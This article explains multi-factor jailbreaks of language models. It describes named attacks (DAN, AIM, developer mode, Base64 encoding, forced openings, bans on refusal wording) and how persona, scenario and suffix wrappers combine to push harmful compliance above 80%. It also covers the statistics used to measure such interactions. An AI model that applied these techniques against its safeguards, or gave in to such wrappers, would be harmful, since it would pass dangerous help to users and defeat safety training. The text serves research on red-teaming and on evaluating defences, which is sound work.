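# Multi-factor jailbreaks: attacks on language models that depend on combinations of prompt features

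## What a multi-factor jailbreak is

A jailbreak is a prompt that leads a safety-trained language model to give harmful help it would otherwise refuse. A multi-factor jailbreak works only when several features of the prompt are present together. For instance, a prompt might give the model a role to play and a fixed form for its answer, and the model would refuse if either were missing. Many jailbreaks in circulation have several features but aren't necessarily multi-factor in this sense, because one of the features may be enough on its own. A developer who tests each feature only separately will miss a multi-factor jailbreak, because each feature will seem harmless.

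### How models learn to refuse, and how researchers score an attack

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection and gains most of its abilities, including some that nobody planned. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and, in what researchers call safety training, to decline certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. The training signal for this last stage comes from people or another AI model comparing answers. The model therefore learns to refuse by generalising from examples, and it can generalise badly.

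*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes an attack as replacing a request that the model declines with an altered version. The attack succeeds if the model answers the original request. Often the attacker leaves the request unchanged and only adds text around it, called the wrapper.

A person or another model then judges whether each output counts as an answer. Wei and colleagues labeled the outputs by hand because many were encoded or garbled. They sorted them into refusals, on-topic answers to the harmful request, and unclear cases, such as a reply about bath bombs to a question about bombs. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the model gives the requested help. They did not grade the quality of answers, so a confident but wrong answer counts as a success. Their main test set had only 32 requests, so each one changes the success rate by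 about three percentage points.

### Persona, framing and formatting

A factor is a prompt feature that researchers can vary, and its levels are its possible settings. Three factors are very common, and all of them have innocent uses, such as in a question about why volcanoes erupt.

A persona is a role that the user assigns to the model, such as a grumpy sea captain, or claims for themselves, such as a geology teacher. Framing is the scenario or purpose around the question, such as an explanation for a scene in a school play or for a museum label. Formatting sets the form of the prompt or the answer. For example, the user may ask for a table, exactly six lines, or a reply that opens with a particular word.

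People routinely use these features for ordinary work, so a developer cannot simply train a model to refuse whenever one appears. The boundaries between them are also unclear. A school play has characters and its script has a layout, so one sentence can set all three factors at once. Features that occur together like this are hard to tell apart afterwards.

### Three ways in which features can combine

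Suppose a tester sends the same 100 harmful requests in four versions: plain, with a persona, with a format instruction, and with both. The rates in the next three tables are invented.

One feature may suffice. Here the persona does everything and the format instruction nothing:

| | No format instruction | Format instruction |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 2% | 2% |
| Persona | 60% | 60% |

Several features may each add a little. The persona is worth 20 points and the format instruction 15, whether or not the other is there:

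| | No format instruction | Format instruction |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 2% | 17% |
| Persona | 22% | 37% |

Or the attack may work only when both are present:

| | No format instruction | Format instruction |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 2% | 3% |
| Persona | 4% | 60% |

Only the last table shows a multi-factor jailbreak in the strict sense. In that table, the format instruction adds one point without the persona and 56 points with it. Statisticians call it an interaction when one factor's effect depends on the setting of another.

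The additive table causes confusion because the combination also beats its strongest part there, by 15 points, even though neither feature makes the other more effective. A report that a combined attack did better than any of its ingredients is thus compatible with both tables, and a reader needs all four cells to know which one applies. The averages also don't show which features each request responds to. The 37% could consist entirely of requests that one feature alone unlocks, or it could include some that need both and others that either feature unlocks.

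### The first collections

Users of ChatGPT found jailbreaks by trial and error and shared them online before anyone studied them systematically. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) collected 78 of these prompts from a sharing site. Three of the researchers sorted the prompts independently, compared results, and sorted them again under revised categories. This produced ten patterns in three types. Pretending changes the context of the conversation but keeps its purpose, as in role play or mock research experiments. Attention shifting changes both the context and the purpose, for example to translating a text or continuing a story. In privilege escalation, the user tells the model that its restrictions no longer apply, often by announcing a special mode.

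Liu and colleagues allowed a prompt to have more than one pattern. Pretending appeared in 97.44% of the 78 prompts, privilege escalation in 17.96% and attention shifting in 6.41%, or 76, 14 and 5 prompts. These shares add up to well over 100%, so many prompts evidently had more than one pattern. Only two prompts did not use pretending, so at least 12 of the 14 privilege-escalation prompts must have used it too.

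Liu and colleagues tested every prompt with 40 prohibited questions, five times each, on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and checked the answers by hand. They report that privilege-escalation prompts that combined several techniques were more likely to succeed. But the collection has so few examples of escalation on its own that it can hardly show whether the combination helped or one ingredient was strong. They also tested the prompts as their inventors wrote them, without removing one feature while keeping the rest.

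### Two failure modes

Wei and colleagues went further and asked why jailbreaks work at all. They proposed two failure modes of safety training.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" calls one cause of jailbreaks competing objectives. A model is trained to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. One attack in the paper tells the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. The model complies because the instruction looks harmless and training penalises refusing harmless instructions. After that opening, a refusal would be an odd continuation, so the model goes on to answer the request. On GPT-4 this attack succeeded on 22% of the 32 requests, but on only 6% when the researchers replaced the phrase with a plain greeting. Another attack, which forbids the usual wording of refusals, succeeded on 25%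 of the requests, but on none when the researchers inverted the rules.

The other failure mode, mismatched generalization, arises because pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training. GPT-4 had learned to follow instructions written in Base64, a standard way of writing data as strings of letters and digits, but its safety training probably contained few or no refusals of Base64 requests. Its ability to read Base64 made it vulnerable to these requests, which the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand.

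The Base64 attack has two parts, an encoded request and a demand for an encoded answer, and Wei and colleagues tested each part alone. That gives a real version of the invented tables:

| | GPT-4, plain answer | GPT-4, encoded answer | Claude v1.3, plain answer | Claude v1.3, encoded answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 6% | 0% | 3% |
| Encoded request | 9% | 34% | 0% | 38% |

The pair has a far larger effect than the sum of its parts' separate effects, which would be about 12% on GPT-4 and 3% on Claude. The samples are small (34% is eleven requests), but the pattern holds on both models.

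Their larger combinations are harder to interpret. One combines the demanded opening, the ban on refusal wording and the full Base64 attack. It succeeded on 56% of requests on GPT-4, against 34% for its strongest ingredient, and on 66% on Claude v1.3, against 38%. Adding up the ingredients' separate gains over the plain request would predict 75% on GPT-4 and 54% on Claude. Only the Claude result exceeds its prediction, by four requests, so only that result hints that the parts strengthened one another.

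A version with still more constraints on style, content and format reached 94% on GPT-4, and 93% on a set of 317 requests that the researchers had not seen while designing their attacks. They also tested some of its ingredients alone, and the strongest of these reached 38%. Wei and colleagues concluded that combinations of simple attacks may be the hardest kind to defend against, partly because there are so many of them. The complex combinations failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo, however, while popular role-play prompts worked on it almost every time.

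### Why different weaknesses might reinforce each other

The two failure modes suggest a reason for joint effects. As a simplification, suppose that a model refuses when a learned push towards refusal outweighs the pull towards answering. An unfamiliar encoding weakens the push, because safety training included few examples like it. An instruction to begin the answer with particular words strengthens the pull. Each change may be too small to make the model answer on its own, while the two together are enough. The measured rates would then look like those in the last invented table. Two features that exploit the same weakness are more likely to be redundant. For example, an instruction to sound agreeable adds little once the model has begun an agreeable answer.

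One feature can also block a way of refusing that another leaves open. A model that reads an encoded request may still begin a refusal in plain words. Asking for an encoded answer as well can prevent this. Wei and colleagues take the benefit of encoded answers as a sign that the first words of the output influence whether the model refuses. Demanding a particular opening exploits the same property.

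A more recent proposal relies on only one of the failure modes. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) suggests that a model can resist each of several techniques alone and still fail when they are combined, because safety training did not cover the combination. On this view, the features need not exploit different weaknesses.

These explanations are not settled. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the internals of GPT-4 or Claude, and they describe their evidence for the two failure modes as indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls them a prominent hypothesis and says the specific reasons for such failures are not well enough understood. Features can also interfere with each other. In most of the role-play wrappers, Claude v1.3 refused every request, even a harmless control question. Adding a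 persona to an otherwise effective wrapper might well have made it less effective against that model.

### Well-known jailbreaks, taken apart

*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) gives a finer classification of the parts of an attack, called PIAtlas. Its six classes are based on what the attacker changes while keeping the request the same: the instruction itself, its apparent source, its legibility, the reason to comply, the situation, or the form of the response. A persona for the model and a fictional framing both change the situation. A role the user claims or a real-world purpose counts as a reason to comply. Formatting mostly falls under the form of the response, though an encoded request belongs under legibility.

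PIAtlas mainly covers prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or its user, for example from inside an email that an AI assistant reads. A jailbreak attacks the model's own safety training, though the two kinds of attack overlap. But Damianakis and Psounis also map the categories of 44 earlier schemes onto their own, and as part of this they break down several famous jailbreaks. The table shows their breakdown alongside the success rates that Wei and colleagues measured in 2023.

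| Jailbreak | Features, by kind | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | persona of an unrestricted AI; required opening | 75% | 0% |
| Developer mode | claimed special mode; cancelled policies; required opening | 53% | 0% |
| Developer mode with rant | claimed special mode; cancelled policies; a show of objection before compliance | 50% | 9% |
| Evil Confidant | villain persona; cancelled policies; required opening | 0% | 0% |

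DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is probably the best-known multi-factor jailbreak. It combines an unrestricted persona with a required opening for the model's reply. The "grandma" jailbreak combines a persona, a story and an appeal to sympathy.

Evil Confidant combines almost exactly the same kinds of ingredients as developer mode, yet it failed on every request. When Wei and colleagues moved it into the system prompt, which normally holds the application's standing instructions, it succeeded on 53% of requests on GPT-4. A list of ingredients therefore does not predict whether an attack works. It also does not show which ingredients the successful attacks needed, because nobody in these tests ran AIM without its persona or without its opening.

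Combining features is common beyond the famous examples. Damianakis and Psounis found that 38% of 4,663 attack templates from public prompt-injection benchmarks used a single class of technique, while the median template used two classes and three narrower techniques. An AI model assigned these labels, and they agreed closely with one researcher's check of a sample of 300 templates. Attackers combined classes more often in a competition against an email assistant with live defences, where only about 4% of the sampled templates used a single class. But only 1.4% of the distinct submissions to that competition achieved their objective, so the popularity of combinations is poor evidence that combining features makes an attack succeed.

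## How joint effects are measured

Researchers combine the four success rates for a pair of features in different ways, so the same results can pass one test for a joint effect and fail another.

### Interaction between two features

Let p stand for a success rate, with one digit for each feature: 1 if the prompt has it and 0 if not. With persona first and framing second, p₁₀ is the rate with only a persona and p₁₁ the rate with both. The interaction is

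p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀

Suppose a model answers 2% of harmful requests when they are plain, 4% with a persona, 10% with a framing and 50% with both. The persona alone adds 2 points and the framing alone adds 8, so if the effects were additive, the model would answer 12% with both. It answers 50%, so the interaction is 38 points.

The formula is symmetric in the two features. The persona adds 2 points without the framing and 40 with it, and the framing adds 8 points without the persona and 46 with it. Both differences are 38, so the interaction does not show which feature amplifies the other.

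Published figures don't always use this definition. Frank Yates, a pioneer of factorial experiments (which test combinations of several factors), halved the difference, as Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026) explain in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*. His method gives 19 points here. A linear regression that codes absence as −1 and presence as +1 gives a coefficient of 9.5 for the same data.

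### The choice of scale

One way to predict the combined effect of two features is to add their separate effects in percentage points. Another is to multiply the factors by which each changes the success rate. If a persona doubles the success rate and a framing multiplies it by five, one might expect the pair to multiply it by ten. A third way applies the same multiplication to the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of the odds, which turns the multiplication into addition.

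The table compares the three predictions for the example above and for a second one, with rates of 5%, 20%, 20% and 50%.

| Assumption about the separate effects | Rates of 2%, 4%, 10% | Rates of 5%, 20%, 20% |
|---|---|---|
| They add percentage points | 12% | 35% |
| They multiply the odds | 18% | 54% |
| They multiply the success rate | 20% | 80% |
| Observed with both features | 50% | 50% |

In the first example, the pair exceeds all three predictions. In the second, the interaction is +15 points in probability but about −0.17 in log-odds, so the features seem to reinforce each other on the probability scale and slightly weaken each other on the log-odds scale. The choice of statistical model determines the scale, though researchers often don't mention this. *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity* (Richardson and colleagues, 2023)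 points out that the interaction term in a logistic regression, a standard tool for yes-or-no outcomes, tests for a departure from multiplied odds, not from added percentage points.

Epidemiologists have had this problem for decades. In *Interpretation of interaction*, Berrington de González and Cox (2007) discuss a study of lung cancer in which, compared with people who had neither exposure, those who only smoked had 21.7 times the risk, those exposed only to asbestos had 10.2 times, and those with both exposures had 43.1 times. Adding the excess risks predicts 30.9 for both exposures, and multiplying the risks predicts 221.3. The observed risk was above the additive prediction, though not significantly, and far below the multiplicative one. They argue that the choice of scale should depend on the purpose, and that differences in probability suit questions about how many people are affected.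 By the same reasoning, a developer who wants to know how many more harmful requests succeed when features are combined should measure the effect in percentage points.

Percentage points are less suited to explaining what happens inside a model. If two features get a model to answer only in combination, as the previous section suggested, their effects inside the model may still simply add up. The success rate shows an interaction because neither effect is large enough on its own to make the model answer. Berrington de González and Cox likewise warn that a statistical interaction does not imply synergy in the underlying mechanism.

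Some interactions remain on any scale that preserves the order of success rates. Suppose a persona raises the success rate from 10% to 30% on plain requests but lowers it from 60% to 40% on requests with a framing. On every such scale, the persona still has a positive effect on plain requests and a negative effect on framed ones. Berrington de González and Cox call these interactions qualitative and note that they are relatively rare.

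### Floors and ceilings

A success rate must fall between 0% and 100%, which limits the interactions that a test can find. If one feature alone raises the rate from 2% to 60% and another alone raises it from 2% to 70%, additivity predicts 128% for the combination. Even a combination that always worked would have an interaction of −28 points. Techniques that are strong alone therefore tend to look as if they interfere with each other.

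If a model refuses every prompt, all four rates are 0% and so is the interaction, even though the features may have brought the model closer to answering. Log-odds don't help, because they have no finite value at 0% or 100%. In the Base64 test by Wei and colleagues, two of the four rates for Claude v1.3 were 0%, so a researcher would have to adjust the counts before computing an interaction in log-odds.

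### Three features

With a format instruction as a third feature there are eight versions of each request. The three-way interaction is the amount by which the interaction between persona and framing changes when the format instruction is present:

p₁₁₁ − p₁₁₀ − p₁₀₁ − p₀₁₁ + p₁₀₀ + p₀₁₀ + p₀₀₁ − p₀₀₀

It is easy to confuse this with a simpler quantity, the total excess of the full combination over what the three isolated effects predict:

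p₁₁₁ − p₁₀₀ − p₀₁₀ − p₀₀₁ + 2p₀₀₀

Katsoulis and Bamia (2020) show in *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* that the total excess equals the three-way interaction plus all three two-way interactions, each taken with the remaining factor absent. They work with relative risks of disease, but the same algebra holds for success rates. Two invented attacks show why the distinction matters:

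| Features present | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% |
| Persona | 4% | 4% |
| Framing | 10% | 10% |
| Format instruction | 2% | 2% |
| Persona and framing | 50% | 12% |
| Persona and format instruction | 4% | 4% |
| Framing and format instruction | 10% | 10% |
| All three | 50% | 50% |
| **Total excess** | **38 points** | **38 points** |
| **Three-way interaction** | **0 points** | **38 points** |

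In attack A the format instruction has no effect, while attack B needs all three features. Testing only the plain request, each feature alone and the full combination would give identical results for both attacks. Katsoulis and Bamia also note that two-way and three-way terms may cancel, making the total zero even when there are joint effects.

### An example from code generation

Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) report the total excess under the name of three-way interaction in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*. Their experiment has nothing to do with jailbreaks, since the models wrote ordinary Python functions, but the factors are similar. Each factor had three levels:

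- **Format:** free-form code, or code wrapped in JSON or XML, two standard ways of structuring data.
- **Persona:** none, a generic developer, or a senior Python developer with 15 years of experience.
- **Urgency, a kind of framing:** none, a request for care, or an emergency with jobs at stake.

Jadhav and colleagues ran each of the 27 conditions on 164 programming problems with five OpenAI models, for a total of 22,140 evaluations. They counted a success when the code passed every test for the problem. For each of the eight combinations with all three features active, they predicted the success rate by adding the effect of each feature on its own to the plain-prompt rate, then subtracted this prediction from the actual rate.

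| Model | Success rate, plain prompt | Average excess over prediction | Combinations more than 2 points below prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.8% | −7.6 points | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-4o | 79.3% | −4.2 points | 5 of 8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87.2% | +1.7 points | 0 of 8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6% | +1.3 points | 2 of 8 |

This analysis excludes the fifth model, o3-mini, because of a ceiling effect. Single features raised its success rate by 20 to 30 percentage points from a base of 59.8%, and adding three such gains to that base would give more than 100%.

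Jadhav and colleagues conclude that combined constraints degrade performance in the GPT-4o family in ways that tests of single features would miss. The combinations did fall short of predictions, but mostly because the features' separate benefits did not add together. Six of the eight combinations still did better than the plain prompt. The largest shortfall came from combining JSON, the senior persona and moderate urgency on GPT-4o-mini, which scored 73.2% against a predicted 85.4%. That was one problem fewer than the plain prompt solved, at 73.8%.

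The shortfall on GPT-4o-mini, which the paper attributes to three constraints, also seems to come almost entirely from two of them, format and urgency. The missing interaction terms can be calculated from the published averages. When the prompt has no persona, format and urgency together fall an average of about 10 points short of additivity. The other two pairs exceed additivity by about one point each, which leaves an average three-way interaction of roughly zero.

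Jadhav and colleagues acknowledge that prompt length is another complication. Each added constraint makes the prompt longer, so length could account for some of the effect. A control with neutral filler text of the same length would help separate the effect of length from that of the constraints.

### Gain over the best component

Many jailbreak studies take the more practical approach of comparing a combination with its strongest component. For two techniques, the gain over the best component is p₁₁ minus the larger of p₁₀ and p₀₁. Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) use this criterion in *Compositional Jailbreaking*, where they call a pair of techniques synergistic if its success rate is higher than that of either technique alone.

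The gain is the natural measure for an attacker choosing what to send. It can be positive without any interaction, as in the additive table earlier, and the two measures can even have opposite signs:

| Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Interaction | Gain over the best component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40% | 50% | 70% | −18 points | +20 points |
| 20% | 5% | 30% | 25% | +10 points | −5 points |

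In the first row, each technique makes the attack more successful when added to the other, but by less than when added to a plain request. In the second row, the interaction is positive because the first technique reduces the attack's success less when combined with the second than when used alone, though an attacker would still do better to leave it out.

Another common but weaker test is whether a combination beats just one of its parts. A strong technique combined with a weak one will usually pass this test even if the weak one contributes nothing.

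Single and paired success rates also have to be compared over the same requests. Bugnot and colleagues computed each pair's success rate only over requests for which both techniques remained recognisable in the final prompt, but computed the single rates over all 520 requests. Filtering the pairs avoids crediting both techniques for a success when only one was present. However, if the remaining requests are easier, the pair's success rate will be higher even if combining the techniques adds nothing. A language model also rewrites each request to apply the techniques, so the wording changes from run to run, and part of any difference may be due to chance.

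### How many requests a test needs

Interactions are harder to measure precisely than single-feature effects. Suppose a tester sends n independent requests in each of the four versions, and individual outcomes have variance s². The estimated effect of the persona, averaged over prompts with and without the framing, has variance s²/n. The estimated interaction adds and subtracts the four rates without averaging them, so its variance is 4s²/n and its standard error is twice as large. Estimating the interaction with the same precision therefore takes four times as many requests. In an experiment with three features, estimating the three-way interaction takes sixteen times as many requests as estimating an averaged main effect with the same precision.

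With 100 requests in each version, the 38-point interaction from the first example has a standard error of about 6 points and a 95% margin of error of about 12, which easily rules out zero. Wei and colleagues used only 32 requests. Their Base64 results imply an interaction of 22 points on GPT-4, with a margin of about 22, and 34 points on Claude v1.3, with a margin of about 18. These margins are rough because the counts are small and the calculation ignores the reuse of requests, but the GPT-4 result is clearly less certain than the raw rates suggest.

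Yates's definition halves both the interaction and its standard error, so the standard error matches that of a main effect but the interaction is no easier to detect. Walwyn and colleagues trace arguments over detecting interactions back to 1935, when the statistician Jerzy Neyman called interactions between two factors "practically undetectable" in experiments of the usual size. Yates replied that only factorial experiments can reveal interactions at all, and both points apply to jailbreaks.

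### Repeated attempts and reused requests

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may fail once and succeed the next time. Some studies count an attack as successful if any of k attempts works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Allowing more attempts changes the interaction as well as the success rates. In the first example, if every request has the same chance of success under a given combination of features, the interaction falls from 38 points with one attempt to about 20 with ten and about −23 with fifty, because by then the framing alone almost always succeeds. Studies that allow different numbers of attempts can therefore reach different conclusions about whether the same two features reinforce each other.

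Collecting ten answers to each of 50 requests gives a better estimate for those 50, but less information about harmful requests in general than collecting one answer to each of 500 different requests.

Most experiments send the same requests in every condition so that differences in difficulty aren't mistaken for effects. The analysis must account for this pairing. One way is to score success as 1 and failure as 0, compute the interaction for each request, and average the results. The spread of these values gives the standard error, which is usually smaller than it would be with a separate set of requests for each condition. Jadhav and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares two conditions by counting only the problems solved in one but not the other. It can show whether two conditions differ, but it doesn't test for an interaction.

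### Errors by the judge

Suppose the judge misses a share m of real successes and wrongly counts a share f of failures as successes. If the true success rate is p, the measured rate is f + (1 − m − f)p. When m and f are the same in all four conditions, the added f cancels out and the interaction shrinks by a factor of 1 − m − f. With m at 10% and f at 5%, an interaction of 38 points is measured as about 32.

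Errors that vary with the format are more dangerous because they can create an apparent interaction where none exists. For example, a persona might raise the success rate from 10% to 40%, whether or not the prompt also asks for a table. If the judge misses half of the harmful answers that come as tables, the measured rates with a table are 5% and 20%. The persona then seems to add 30 points to ordinary prompts but only 15 to those that ask for a table, an interaction of −15 points caused entirely by the judge's errors.

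Jadhav and colleagues had a similar problem, although they scored answers by running code. Models that put code inside JSON often wrote line breaks in a form that stopped the code from running, so pass rates fell almost to zero until the researchers corrected for this. Without the correction, they would have measured a very large effect of format that had little to do with the models' programming ability.

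A judge's overall accuracy doesn't show whether it is equally accurate in every condition. Bugnot and colleagues used a model to label answers as safe or unsafe. It matched 94.35% of the labels in a separate dataset, but its accuracy may have differed on encrypted, translated and fictional answers. Researchers can check a sample from every condition by hand, or test how much doubtful labels could change the result. In the experiment on personas, scenarios and suffixes in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026), worst-case relabelling of the uncertain answers could reverse the sign of an interaction.

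### Many comparisons

Ten features form 45 pairs. If none of them interacted and a researcher tested each pair at the usual 5% level, about two would appear significant by chance. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 90%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 0.05 to about 0.001. A stricter threshold requires more requests to detect the same effect.

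Bugnot and colleagues compared the observed rates of 132 ordered pairs on three models without significance tests, so a small chance difference could make a pair count as synergistic. Jadhav and colleagues used significance tests but chose some comparisons after seeing the results. On GPT-4o-mini, they compared the best single-feature condition with the worst triple combination and found p = 0.004. A Bonferroni correction for all 48 possible pairings of a single feature with a triple would require a p-value of about 0.001 or lower.

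Choosing the best of many combinations also inflates the measured effect, because the top score is partly due to luck. A researcher can avoid this by using one set of requests to choose the combination and another to measure it and each of its parts.

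## Controlled experiments that vary each part of the prompt

Chowdhury and colleagues tested roleplay jailbreaks with every combination of three wrapper features, so their results show directly whether those features strengthen one another.

### A roleplay prompt in eight versions

Chowdhury and colleagues wrote four wrappers on themes from earlier jailbreaks: an academic threat analysis, a military briefing, a red-team exercise (a simulated attack to test defences) and a historical case study. They divided each wrapper into three segments. The persona segment gives the model a role and an assignment. The scenario segment leads into the request and puts it in quotation marks. The suffix follows the request and contains the task and rules as well as the output instructions, so only part of it is formatting.

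The researchers then built a prompt from every combination of segments, without changing the wording or order of the segments they kept. They used 257 harmful requests from AdvBench and 200 from HarmBench, which are both public test sets. They tested four open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B.

A judge model sorted the answers into three groups. Harmful compliance meant concrete help towards a harmful goal, even if it was partial or followed a disclaimer. Refusal meant declining without giving such help. "Other" covered safe discussion, irrelevant text and fragments with too little content to be useful. The judge received the request and the answer but not the wrapper.

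The table gives averages for the first three models, with equal weight for each model, test set and wrapper.

| Segments present | Harmful compliance | Refusal | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% | 8.1% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% | 9.0% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% | 16.7% |
| Suffix | 26.4% | 64.6% | 9.0% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% | 25.8% |
| Persona and suffix | 50.9% | 40.3% | 8.8% |
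| Scenario and suffix | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% | 15.4% |

Each segment has little effect alone. If the separate effects added up, the scenario and suffix together would produce harmful compliance on 32% of requests, and the complete wrapper on 36%. The actual rates are about twice as high. Each pair has a larger effect than the sum of its two segments' separate effects, by 34 percentage points for scenario and suffix, 27 for persona and scenario, and 21 for persona and suffix. These interactions are also positive in log-odds computed from the same averages, so they don't depend on the choice of scale.

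The persona adds only about 4 points to a plain request, so it would look almost harmless if tested alone. It adds 31 points to the scenario and 25 to the suffix, but only 14 when both are present, because those two already produce most of the effect. The complete wrapper scores 54 points higher than its strongest single segment but only 14 higher than its strongest pair. The three-way interaction is about −38 points, even though the full effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects by about 45. So these wrappers are multi-factor jailbreaks that depend mainly on pairs, and none of the three segments is indispensable on average.

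How strong a pair looks depends on the outcome measured. Combining a persona with a scenario leaves almost the same refusal rate as combining a scenario with a suffix, but the scenario and suffix produce 15 points more harmful compliance. With the persona and scenario, a quarter of the answers neither refuse nor give usable harmful help. Counting every non-refusal as a success would therefore make the two pairs look about equally strong.

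### Differences between the models

Chowdhury and colleagues later extended the experiment to Qwen3. They give the rates for the plain request and the complete wrapper separately for each model and test set:

| Model | AdvBench, plain | AdvBench, complete wrapper | HarmBench, plain | HarmBench, complete wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5% | 90.1% | 27.8% | 69.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.5% | 85.9% | 14.5% | 67.9% |
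| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.1% | 92.2% | 35.4% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0% | 97.3% | 25.0% | 86.0% |

The wrapper adds at least 85 points on AdvBench for every model, but only 40 to 61 on HarmBench. The models already comply with many HarmBench requests without the wrapper, so part of the success there is not due to the jailbreak.

Comparing the three-model averages with the four-model averages gives rough figures for Qwen3. The suffix alone seems to have raised its harmful compliance from 12.5% to about 50%, while the scenario alone left it at about 10%. Together they raised it to about 85%. The scenario and suffix therefore still reinforced each other, but the suffix alone came much closer to being a jailbreak in Qwen3 than in the other models. Qwen3 could also write answers of up to 512 tokens, compared with 256 for the others, which gave it more room to supply harmful detail.

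### How certain the interactions are

These are the main results across all four models, in percentage points of harmful compliance. The first two effects are for prompts without the persona.

| Effect | Average | 95% interval | Worst case if "other" labels are wrong | Worst case if uncertain labels are wrong too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the scenario to the suffix | +38.4 | 36.8 to 40.1 | +30.3 to +47.7 | +9.9 to +57.2 |
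| Adding the suffix to the scenario | +53.7 | 51.9 to 55.4 | +38.3 to +63.0 | +17.9 to +66.1 |
| Adding the persona to both | +12.4 | 10.8 to 14.0 | +3.1 to +26.0 | −26.5 to +46.3 |
| Scenario–suffix interaction without the persona | +35.0 | 32.9 to 37.0 | +11.4 to +51.8 | −10.2 to +64.4 |
| Scenario–suffix interaction with the persona | −9.2 | −11.4 to −6.9 | −41.8 to +12.4 | −76.3 to +53.5 |

The 95% intervals are narrow because Chowdhury and colleagues resampled only the requests and held the models, wrappers and labels fixed. Labelling is a much larger source of uncertainty. The judge marked 9,302 of 58,496 answers as uncertain, and 8,001 of those counted as harmful compliance. For the last two columns, the researchers set every uncertain label to whichever value would move the result furthest.

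Real errors are unlikely to follow this pattern, and even if they did, the two large additions would stay positive. The interaction without the persona becomes negative only if the uncertain labels are wrong as well. It is much harder to tell whether the scenario and suffix interfere with each other when the persona is present. The negative average comes largely from Qwen3, where the interaction is about −26 points, compared with −3.5 for the other three models. Qwen3 also came closest to complying with everything, so a ceiling effect could explain much of the negative interaction.

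The researchers didn't have people check a representative sample of the final labels, so nobody knows the true error rate or whether it varies with the wrapper.

### Matched benign requests

For every harmful request, the researchers wrote a benign counterpart with the same topic, grammatical form and output format but no harmful goal. They put both in the same versions of the wrapper. The benign answers show whether the model can still help with ordinary questions when a given segment is present. The pairs also served as a reference for measurements inside the models.

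Nobody outside the study validated the counterparts. In the full AdvBench set, one counterpart still asks for something harmful and another is garbled, but neither was in the eight-version experiment.

In later baseline runs, the researchers used the scenario and suffix of the military and red-team wrappers on AdvBench pairs. The judge found harmful content in 32% to 43% of answers to benign requests, depending on the model, compared with 74% to 96% for harmful requests. Under the judge's rules, content can count as harmful even if the user didn't ask for it. Either these wrappers draw out attack material on their own, or the judge misclassifies some of their military and security language as harmful help. Both would make the wrappers look more effective at getting models to fulfill the request itself than they are.

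Many of the benign answers were also poor. With the red-team scenario and suffix, only 14.3% of Llama's benign answers were useful, and the judge rated 57.4% as repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant.

### The system message in the first comparison

Before the eight-version experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues tested 520 AdvBench and 400 HarmBench requests, both plain and in complete wrappers. Models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of the plain requests, depending on the model and test set. With the wrappers, average refusal rates ranged from 0% to 10.4%.

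For Llama and the two Qwen models, however, the plain prompts came with a system message telling the model to be a helpful assistant, and the wrapped prompts didn't. This comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the wrapping from that of removing the system message. Gemma doesn't accept system messages, so neither its plain nor its wrapped prompts had one. Its refusal rate still fell with the wrapped prompts, from 52.7% to 4.2% on AdvBench and from 41.0% to 5.9% on HarmBench.

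The eight-version experiment doesn't have this problem. The researchers applied the same system-message policy to all eight versions, so the policy can't explain any difference between them.

The first comparison also measured refusals by Gemma, Llama and Qwen2.5 more crudely, by matching phrases typical of refusals. This method put Gemma's refusal rate on plain AdvBench requests at 52.7%, while the judge in the later experiment put it at 98.8%. The later experiment used fewer requests and new answers, but the 46-point gap suggests that phrase matching missed many of Gemma's refusals.

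None of the wrapped prompts had a system message, so the system-message problem doesn't affect comparisons between the wrappers. On AdvBench, the first three models refused 12.7% to 17.3% of prompts in the historical wrapper but less than 1% of those in the academic wrapper, which was built from the same kinds of parts.

### What caused the effects

The eight versions differ only in their segments, so adding a segment caused the change in the answers, at least for these models, requests and wrappers. But each segment combines several features, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The suffix, for example, might work through its output instructions, its rules or the way it describes the task.

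Prompt length may also contribute to the effect, because the researchers didn't include a version with neutral text of the same length. Some segments may also make more sense together. For example, the red-team suffix asks for an after-action report, which fits better when the prompt has already described an exercise. Part of the interaction might therefore come from the prompt's coherence and have little to do with persona or scenario as such.

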